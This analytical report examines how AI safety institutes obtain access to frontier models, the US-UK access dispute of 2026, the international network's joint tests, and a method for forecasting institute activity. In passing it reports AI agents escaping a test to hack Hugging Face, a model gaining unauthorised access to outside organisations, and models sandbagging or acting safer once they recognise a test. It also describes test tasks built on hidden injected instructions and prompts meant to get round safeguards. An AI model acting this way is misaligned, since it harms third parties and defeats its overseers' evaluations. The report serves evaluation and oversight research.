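An AI safety institute can have good staff, a sensible mandate and freedom to publish, and still have no new models to test. Companies own the most advanced models, and outsiders usually see them before release only if the company agrees. The research on international organisations doesn't measure this kind of dependence. A customs union's secretariat, for example, needs trade figures from governments, but those governments are members that have promised to cooperate.

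Institutes depend heavily on access from companies to test models before release, but without it they can still test some capable models that are free to download.

### What testers need from a company

Access can mean several things, and each lets testers find out something different.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get the model to do |
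| The model before release | Weaknesses that the developer can still fix in time |
| A version with safeguards off or loosened | What the model could do if somebody got round its safeguards or stole it |
| The model's internal workings | Whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a test |
| Information about its training | Whether it has already seen the test questions |

Safeguards can limit what testers learn about a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone but blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. If a tester asks Fable to attack a computer network and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether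 the model could have carried out the attack.

How long testers have access also matters. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to break into Zero Energy, so a tester who had the model for only one day would have missed most of the break-ins. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which makes their results less reliable.

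### Having the model is not enough

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article on how to make the results of such evaluations useful. Forecasters could easily miss the point made in its title. An institute might announce an agreement with every leading company and still learn very little.

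Access matters partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model could then hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, or act more safely than it would in ordinary use. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. A tester who sees only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether it is behaving as it normally would. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning they can examine what happens inside the model as well as what it writes.

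Companies have reasons to refuse access to their models, since a leak could expose their most valuable property. Testers also have secrets, above all their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. This is especially hard for a government institute whose questions about weapons are classified.

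### Voluntary access

The British institute can't compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. The government has shown little interest in passing it. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a July 2025 question about whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems and did not promise the institute any new powers.

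MPs returned to the subject in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The chair of the science committee wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Access is also voluntary in the United States, but companies have stronger reasons to agree. An executive order in June 2026 set up a preview that lets the government see certain models before anyone else outside the company. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the preview lasts thirty days and a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

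Ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users, so it suspended the models for every customer. The government later lifted the restriction, but companies that saw this happen will probably hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" preview.

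### Legal access

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the EU's AI Office demand information and documents from the makers of general-purpose models (Article 91). The Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes an early use of these powers. The Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

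So far, the public record shows the Office using its powers to request information, which gives it much less than access to an unreleased model for testing would. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't specify what that means.

### Models that anyone can download

An institute needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model. It can run the model on its own computers, try to remove its safeguards, examine its internal workings and repeat the test a year later. The US centre could evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement with the company because DeepSeek had published their weights.

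By the time an institute can download an open model, so can everybody else, and the developer can't recall it. Open models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so an institute that tested only open models would be late to notice a dangerous new ability. Testing them is still real evaluation work, so an institute that has published no tests after two or three years can't put all the blame on the companies.

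### The interruption of autumn 2026

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British institute did not get to test before release. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to expand access "as quickly as possible". IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

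On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises their report and the reactions to it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also helping to run the US centre. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they’re American companies".

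A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered these models.

The same official told Politico that US policy had been to review every new frontier model first. If so, the policy did not always keep British testers out, since they had worked on GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. The US reviewers may have finished with that model in time for the British to test it.

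On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Narayan. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the White House and two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report. In November the British institute was again testing an OpenAI model before its launch.

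The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual interruption was probably longer, at least for Anthropic's models. On 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, the company released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and any testing before release would have had to start even earlier.

It's hard to say how much testing Britain lost, because its riskiest hacking tests were still on hold for most of September after the August accident. Some of the tests it would have wanted to run on Mythos 5.1 might have had to wait anyway.

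### Does goodwill make testers cautious?

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, from a group critical of today's evaluation system, points out that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements. A tester who publishes a damaging result may worry about losing access to the next model. Since September, the British institute has also had to worry about offending the White House.

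There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a result, and it has published unwelcome ones, including a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. This doesn't rule out softening, because outsiders never see the reports that an institute tones down or drops. A better check would be to compare how it writes about open and closed models with similar weaknesses. It can test open models without the companies' help, so a consistently harsher tone about them would suggest that it was being careful with the companies.

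Defenders of voluntary access can reply that it has worked better than the law. The British institute had access to Mythos and Fable before their release and has tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). RUSI adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may be more open with a tester that can't punish it for the results.

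This is weaker evidence against legal powers than it looks. Brussels obtained Mythos 5 by negotiating, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express. By then, the AI Office had been able to enforce its rules for only about a month. The American export restrictions in June may also have contributed to the delay. The comparison is therefore mostly between two governments that relied on goodwill, one of which had much more of it. A fairer test will be whether the AI Office can obtain an unreleased model when a company doesn't want to share it.

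A British law requiring companies to share their models might have helped in September, because it would have given a company a good reason to turn down a White House request. But a law covering models on sale in Britain might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations at first. And if the US government issued an export order instead of a request, a company could obey both governments by not selling the model in Britain.

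### A fifth predictor, in two parts

Secure access should count as a fifth predictor alongside staffing, autonomy, mandate and founding conditions, but mainly for forecasts about testing before release. The British institute kept working through the interruption and would have counted as active over any twelve-month period that included it. Access isn't enough by itself, since the American centre went quiet even though it is part of the government with the strongest claim to early access.

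Access to models works best as a predictor when it is split into two scores, depth and security. Depth measures how many leading companies share models with testers now, how early they share them, and whether the safeguards are off. Security measures how hard it would be to take that access away. It is low if one company or a foreign government can end access overnight, and high if ending it would take a court ruling or a new law. A combined score would hide the difference between deep access that could vanish and shallow access that is likely to last.

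| | Depth | Security |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | High | Low: companies can refuse, and the White House can lean on them |
| US government | Probably high | Medium: voluntary, but risky for a company to refuse |
| EU AI Office | Low so far | Medium: backed by law, but new and disputed |
| Any institute testing open models | High, but only after release | High for models already published |

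Access scores should be based on the terms of an arrangement, never on the number of models an institute has tested, because that would use activity to predict activity. The scores also overlap with the other predictors. Companies have more reason to share models with testers who find real flaws, which takes good staff, and Britain regained access through a minister's lobbying.

Most smaller institutes probably score low on depth of access, because a company with a launch date to meet has little reason to brief ten governments. The first serious test a new institute runs is therefore likely to be of an open model. A forecaster who waits for it to examine the next GPT or Claude before release could wrongly conclude that the institute is hollow.

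## Is the international network testing AI, or mostly meeting?

The Network now mostly meets and writes guidance. Its members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and they designed all three to compare testing methods, not to find out whether a model was dangerous. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they released a guide for other testers. The British account of the meeting includes no plan for a fourth joint test.

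### A forum without an office

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a mission statement. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a "forum" for technical experts and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries outside the group. The wording leaves each member free to do very little, because members "plan" to share research results "as appropriate" and their work on testing "may include" joint exercises.

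The United States was the Network's first chair. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, at their San Francisco meeting members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. They don't appear to have published a charter since, and the Network has no known staff or budget of its own. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended a secretariat to coordinate the work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considered a secretariat and joint funding in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

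Governments and foundations did pledge more than $11 million around the launch, but the money was for research on synthetic content, meaning images, audio and text made by AI. None of it was for running the Network. (The total seems to include only the first of four annual payments of $1.8 million from South Korea.)

Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025. Its institute publishes accounts of the meetings and took responsibility for turning the discussions into written guidance. This saves the cost of an office, but it makes the Network depend on one national institute that also has models to test.

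### The record so far

| Date | Meeting | Joint output |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Mission statement, statement on risk assessment, first joint test |
| February 2025 | Paris, around the AI summit | Second joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content |
| December 2025 | San Diego | New name, British coordinator |
| February 2026 | Planned for the India AI Impact Summit | List of agreed principles and open questions |
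| July 2026 | Seoul | First best-practice guide |

The Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul meetings all took place alongside large AI research conferences, which many of the experts would be attending anyway. Meeting therefore takes members little extra effort, so regular meetings are weak evidence that they care about the work. Attendance is also an imperfect guide to who contributes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members at the Vancouver meeting and left out Kenya, which had contributed to the test published there.

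### What the joint tests found

For the first test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public sets of questions to see whether they would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged in its report on the pilot that two of the three sets were probably too easy to show differences between good models.

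The teams' results didn't match at first. On school maths problems, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the Americans had put more effort into their instructions to the model.

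Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which covered ten languages. The members translated 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts were about privacy, crime or intellectual property, and others were designed to get round a model's safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the grades. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked similar across languages, but the human reviewers found discrepancies in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automated grades could have thought a model's safeguards worked equally well in every language.

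This test also had a cybersecurity part, led by Britain. Its headline figure of 130,000 prompts comes from 13,000 prompts that the testers ran ten times each.

The third test was the largest, and it examined AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts it at about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. The breakdown by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, adds up to 158 different tasks, which the members used in nine languages. The tasks were of three kinds:

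- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport.
- **A harmless job with a trap.** The agent has to read a file, for example, and the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to somebody else.
- **A harmless job with an unnoticed risk**, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The larger model passed at most 57 per cent of the tasks in any language, and the smaller one at most 35 per cent. In the earlier tests of ordinary conversation, the best pass rates were around 99 per cent. The drop is worrying, but a failure doesn't always mean the agent did something harmful. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or, on some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools.

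One of the two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient. In a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise, run by Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the test setup may have caused some of those failures.

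These exercises resemble measurement laboratories weighing the same object and comparing their readings. This is real technical work, and the Singaporean maths score shows why it matters. But it differs from what a national institute does when it tests a new model for dangerous abilities. The models in the first two tests were already public. In the third, the members hid the models' names, so outsiders can't connect a weak result with a company.

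The Network is not currently active in testing if it is held to the minimum suggested earlier for a national institute, which is a test of a named model within the past twelve months.

### What the guide commits members to

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published after the San Diego meeting. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should know why they are running a test, report how uncertain the results are, explain the main findings in plain language and consider different languages and cultures. Governments are unlikely to object to any of this. The open questions are more interesting, particularly how much testers should publish when a full description of a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce it.

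Some members followed up on these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that by July, Singapore's institute had written about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should share, and France's about what to test first when money is short. A purely ceremonial body would probably not have produced serious answers to three of the five questions within about five months.

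The Seoul guide, *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most substantial document so far. It gives practical advice to third-party evaluators, such as private testing firms, who want to run existing tests that a computer can grade. For example, evaluators often adjust their instructions until a model performs well, which makes its score too high on the questions they used for the adjustments. The guide therefore recommends using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen for the final result.

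This would be a drawback for a small testing firm. With 100 questions, only about 25 might be left for the final result. If the model answered half of them correctly, the standard error would be 10 percentage points, too large to separate most competing models. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that the number of questions usually matters more.

The guide doesn't commit members to anything, including following it, running a certain number of tests or accepting one another's results. A commitment to accept one another's results would have been valuable, because a company could then show the results of one test to several governments instead of repeating the test for each.

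The guide also leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps its users. It therefore doesn't cover much of the British institute's best-known work or any of the subject of the third joint test. The members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance. The bibliography lists 27 works but none of the reports on the joint tests, although some of the guide's advice matches the lessons in those reports, such as checking AI judges against people.

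### Coding the record

Gray's 2026 scheme compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own recent past. For the Network, the raw counts are small:

| Year | Meetings | New joint tests | New joint guidance | Position on Gray's grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, from November | 1 | 1 | 0 | None, because there is no past to compare |
| 2025 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 0 | Life (growth) |
| 2026, to July | 1 or 2 | 0 | 2 | Depends on what counts as activity |

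The meeting counts are uncertain. The second test's report carries the dates of an event in Paris but doesn't describe a Network meeting there, and the meeting in India was only planned when the members announced it. The growth in 2025 is also partly due to the first row covering only about six weeks, since almost any body that kept going would have grown from such a short starting period.

The Network's classification for 2026 depends on which activities are counted. If only joint tests count, activity fell from two in 2025 to none in 2026, and the Network is in decline if meetings also fell or in stagnation if they held steady. If only guidance counts, activity rose, and the Network is in the change state whether meetings fell or held steady. If all joint publications count, the total went from three in 2025 (two tests and the research agenda) to two in 2026, which could reasonably be called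 stable or falling.

Gray advises counting what the mandate calls for, which favours "change". In the mission statement, the members' work on testing aims for common best practices, and it "may include" joint exercises but doesn't have to. On this reading, the members ran tests to learn how to write good guidance and have since written some.

That reading is generous, though, because the guide skips the harder subject that the members had just studied, and there is no public evidence yet that an outside tester has used it. Nobody has a reason to dislike the Seoul guide, whereas the OEEC's new work when it became the OECD included reviews of individual countries that their governments could dislike. "Change" is the best code for now, but a second year of general advice without a new test or a guide to testing agents would look more like stagnation.

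### Did the United States withdraw?

Rost (2026) judges the Network more harshly in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI. Rost writes that the United States withdrew from joint testing, which made the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

The record partly supports this. The Americans helped to lead the first test, contributed analysis to the cybersecurity part of the second, and took no part in the third. Later accounts of the second test also omit them, including *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The omission may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the full 2026 report covers the language part of the test and the Americans were credited for the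 cybersecurity part.

However, not joining one test is a smaller step than withdrawing from a commitment, and the mission statement never required anyone to join. The only source Rost cites for the sentence is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the renaming of the British institute, which is an unlikely source of evidence for an American decision.

NIST's account is very different. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, contributed to the points of agreement and would stay in the discussions. NIST has an obvious interest in presenting its centre as a leader, and it even credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the centre only got that name seven months later. But other evidence supports the main claim. American representatives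 attended the Vancouver meeting, and the Seoul guide openly builds on a NIST draft and refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American institutes.

Rost is roughly right about joint testing but wrong, or at least premature, about coordination. The other nine members ran the largest test without the Americans, who then helped shape the guidance.

NIST's account dates from February 2026, though, and Rost's paper from April, both before the US centre reportedly stopped publishing reports. The British account of the Seoul meeting doesn't list the attendees, and none of the three institutes that wrote follow-up articles was American. American involvement may have shrunk since February.

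### What a body without a secretariat can do

Political scientists call groups like this informal intergovernmental organisations. Their members are known and meet regularly, but they have no treaty or independent secretariat. The G7 is an example. Such groups are common by Roger and Rowan's count, which suggests governments often find them good enough.

Whether meetings are enough depends on the problem. Suppose two institutes can each report their scores in format A or format B. Each gains 3 points if the formats match and nothing if they differ. Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. A few meetings and a shared document can solve a coordination problem like this.

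Sharing secret test results is harder. Suppose each institute gets 3 points if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Withholding then scores higher whatever the other institute does, so both withhold and get 1 point each instead of 3. A secretariat can help by checking whether each institute has shared what it agreed to. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas make a similar distinction between technical bodies, which mostly coordinate or set standards, and political or social ones, where members are more tempted to let others do the work.

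Producing guidance is the easy kind of problem for the Network, which is a good reason to expect that work to continue, but access to unreleased models is the hard kind. When the White House interrupted British access in autumn 2026, the United States and Britain both belonged to the Network, and Britain coordinated it. Even so, a British minister reportedly resolved the interruption by lobbying privately.

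### If the Americans did leave

The United States is still a member. If it left, the research on withdrawals would support two conflicting predictions, because the country is both a founding member and the Network's most powerful economy. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, organisations died at about five times the usual rate in the year after a founding member announced its exit (coefficient 1.664, standard error 0.669).

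The opposite finding, that organisations seem safer after a powerful economy leaves, is much weaker than it looks. Its coefficient is −36.989, which would mean the risk of death practically disappears for a year. An estimate that extreme normally means no organisation in the data died in those years. But only about 0.7 per cent of organisations die in any year, and the data include 100 exits by powerful states. Even if these exits made no difference, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of seeing no deaths in the following year.

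The longer record of withdrawals from international organisations is more useful. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five eventually died. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also count twelve American withdrawals between 1919 and 2011, six of which the United States later reversed, and report that none of those organisations died. The International Tin Council looks like an exception, since they also report that the United States left it in 1982 and that it closed in 1990.

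In some cases an exit pushed the remaining members to act. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s. The agency cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. The Network has no budget to lose, so an American exit would do it less financial harm, but losing NIST's expertise would be serious for a body that writes about measurement.

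The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium, is a less comforting case. Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving, and the association collapsed a few years later because it could no longer influence the market. The United States has similar weight in AI because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based there. But the Network has never controlled access to those companies' models, and if the United States left, the remaining members could still compare their methods on models that anyone can download.

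## How would one forecast the fate of a new institute?

A forecaster can start from the share of comparable organisations that are active, adjust for the new institute's traits, and arrive at a probability that can be checked later. For a small institute with a broad mandate and no secure access to models, this method gives a roughly 40 per cent chance that it will be doing real testing in a few years. Most of the adjustments are judgements, because nobody has measured how strongly these traits predict what happens to AI safety institutes.

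The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the outcome and the date.
2. Choose a base rate, which is how often the outcome happens in a group of similar cases.
3. Score the institute on staffing, independence, mandate, founding and access to models.
4. Adjust the base rate for those scores, allowing for overlap between them.
5. Write down one probability, with the reasons for it.
6. When the date arrives, compare the probability with what happened.

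### Fix the question first

Suppose a government announces an AI safety institute at a summit in early 2027. The institute will be part of a ministry, with 15 staff and a broad mandate. No company has promised it access to unreleased models.

A forecaster can ask whether the institute will run or commission a test of at least one named AI model during 2029, with results that reach a developer, a government or the public. Asking only whether it will be "active" in 2029 is too vague, since careful people already disagree about whether the US centre is active.

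The forecaster should also decide in advance how to treat ambiguous cases. If the institute closes, the answer is no. A renamed institute that keeps its testers counts as the same institute. If no public source names a tested model by the end of March 2030, the answer is no, even though the institute may have been testing in secret. This last rule narrows the forecast to testing that outsiders can see, but it makes the question possible to settle.

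### Choose a base rate

The obvious place to start is Gray's 2018 shares, in which about 52 per cent of organisation-years were alive and 48 per cent were zombie or dead. A forecaster who was certain that the institute would still exist could leave out the dead years, which raises the alive share to 52 out of 90, or 58 per cent. Leaving out founding years, which Gray always codes as alive, lowers it to about 49 per cent.

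These rates are all close to what someone with no data would guess. They also cover trade organisations of all ages, while the question is about an AI institute's third year. The base rate is still useful because it stops a forecaster from starting at 90 per cent after an impressive launch speech, or at 10 per cent out of cynicism about governments.

The next step is easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 52 per cent gives odds of 52 ÷ 48, or about 1.08. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

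### Score the institute

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should move the odds. It is the share of active institutes with some trait, divided by the share of inactive ones with the same trait. A ratio of 1 means the trait is no help, and a ratio below 1 counts against the institute. The rule for using it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The forecaster has to estimate the ratios in this formula rather than take them directly from the published coefficients, because Gray's staffing measure doesn't suit AI institutes and most of the other studies are about closure. One way is to imagine 100 new institutes that will be active in three years and 100 that won't, and ask how many in each group would have started out like this one.

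| Trait at launch | Of 100 that will be active | Of 100 that won't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 staff | 35 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Inside a ministry | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Broad mandate | 54 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Announced at a summit | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| No secured access to models | 56 | 80 | 0.7 |

Every number in this table is a judgement, and the ratios are modest because the evidence is limited. Being inside a ministry gets a 1.0 because the British and American institutes are both inside ministries and have ended up very differently. The broad mandate gets slightly less than 1 only because 15 people who also have to write guidance and brief ministers may never get round to testing. Lack of access would get a much lower ratio if the question required tests before release, but this institute can test open models without permission.

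If the five traits were independent, the forecaster could multiply their ratios. The product is 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.35. This would lower the starting odds of 1.08 to 0.38, a probability of 28 per cent.

### Allow for overlap

Multiplying all the factors together is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a small staff, a summit announcement and a lack of access could all come from a government not being very interested in testing.

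Multiplying the ratios in the table can count one weakness twice. Suppose every institute with about 15 staff also lacked access to models. Then 35 of the first hundred and 50 of the second would have both traits, and the ratio for the pair would be 0.7, the same as for small staff alone. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 would instead give 0.49.

Nobody knows how much the traits overlap in reality, so it is worth trying several assumptions:

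| Assumption | Combined ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traits are independent | 0.35 | 0.38 | 28% |
| They overlap a good deal | 0.59 | 0.64 | 39% |
| They all reflect one weakness | 0.70 | 0.76 | 43% |

The middle row takes the square root of the full product, which gives each piece of evidence half its weight. This is a rough compromise with no theoretical basis. The bottom row uses only the most damaging ratio. A reasonable forecaster would say about 40 per cent and add that the calculation could easily have given 30.

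### Check it with a Brier score

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to grade weather forecasts, now called the Brier score, which forecasters also use in many other fields. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

If the invented institute turns out to be active, a forecast of 40 per cent scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to forecast 50 per cent every time.

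Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 40 per cent can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so. If they say 10 per cent to sound decisive, their expected score worsens to 0.33.

A single forecast reveals very little about a forecaster's skill, since events given a 40 per cent chance happen quite often. It makes sense to forecast every institute at several dates and average the scores. The cases still aren't fully independent, because one decision in Washington or one badly behaved AI agent can affect several institutes in the same month. Thirty such forecasts may therefore contain much less information than thirty about unrelated things.

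### Why not run a regression on the institutes themselves?

Forecasters need to learn from the trade organisations as well, because there are only about ten AI institutes and outsiders don't know the status of most of them.

Suppose we did know, and that 4 of the 10 were active. That is an observed rate of 40 per cent, but the true rate (how often institutes like these stay active in general) could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval that works reasonably well in small samples:

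(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.4, n is 10 and z is 1.96, so the interval is (0.592 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 17 to 69 per cent. Replacing Gray's 52 per cent with those two figures, and keeping the middle assumption about overlap, gives the invented institute a chance of between 11 and 57 per cent. The choice of base rate matters more than any of the likelihood ratios.

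A regression has to estimate the effect of each predictor as well as the overall rate. A common rule of thumb is to have around ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor. Four active institutes are too few for one predictor, let alone five.

With so few cases, useless predictors will also look useful by chance. If five traits had nothing to do with activity and each belonged to four of the ten institutes at random, a given trait would have about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in at least three of the four active institutes. The chance that at least one of the five traits would do so is about 47 per cent, and a researcher who found such a match would probably report it.

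The real predictors are also correlated. Britain's institute has money, specialists, access to models and the Prime Minister's attention, so a regression can't show which of them matters. Separating the effects of staffing and access would require well-staffed institutes that lack access and poorly staffed ones that have it, and there may be only one or two of either.

### Trying it on Britain and the United States

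One can at least try the procedure on the two institutes with the longest records. A forecaster in November 2023 could have asked whether each would have a public test result for a named model in the second half of 2026.

This back-test reuses the ratios above wherever the traits are the same, to limit the benefit of hindsight. Both institutes were inside ministries, began around a summit, had broad aims and had no legal claim on companies' models. The American institute was a new unit with an initial budget of $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*, so it gets the 0.7 ratio for a small staff. The British institute inherited a working team of researchers, which gets a new ratio of 1.5.

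| | Forecast for late 2026 | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | 49% | Active | 0.26 |
| US centre | 39% | No public test results known | 0.15 |

The average is 0.21, only slightly better than forecasting 50 per cent for both. The ratio of 1.5 is somewhat circular, because the idea that an existing team matters comes partly from watching the British institute succeed. Without that ratio, Britain's forecast drops to 43 per cent.

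The American result depends heavily on the question. If the question had covered all of 2026, the centre's work before June might have made the answer yes, and the average score would then have been 0.32, which is worse than guessing. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre's partnership is still producing public work, but DualChem is a borderline case because a set of questions isn't yet a test result, and a coder would have to know what the centre contributed before giving it credit.

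Even where the forecast was broadly right, it was for the wrong reason. The American centre scored badly because it was small, tied to a summit and short of access, yet it tested and published for much of the next two and a half years. Then the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing. Anyone who checked the forecast in September 2025, just after the DeepSeek evaluation, would have judged it wrong.

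In Britain, the forecaster would have badly underestimated the institute. At the launch, they could not have known that a Labour government would enlarge a Conservative prime minister's project, or that the institute would win special permission to hire quickly. Nor could they have foreseen the accident that stopped its riskiest tests in August 2026 or the White House's request the following month. A question that asked only about pre-release tests in early October 2026 could have resolved as no, even though this was the most active institute.

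The access score identified a real weakness, though that weakness hasn't stopped the British institute so far. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise and attributes its success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The committee wants both protected, and it lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits, a further pressure that nobody could have scored in 2023.

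### Signs to watch in the first two years

A forecast made at launch should change as evidence comes in. Four signs are fairly easy to follow from outside:

| Sign | Worrying if | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Director's post | It has no permanent holder for six months | Described in research but untested; the six months is judgement |
| Technical hires | After a year, only a handful of people can run tests | Indirect research on staffing; the number is judgement |
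| First named model tested | There is none after 24 months | Judgement |
| Gap since the last publication | It is much longer than the institute's usual gap | Research recommends the comparison; the cut-off is judgement |

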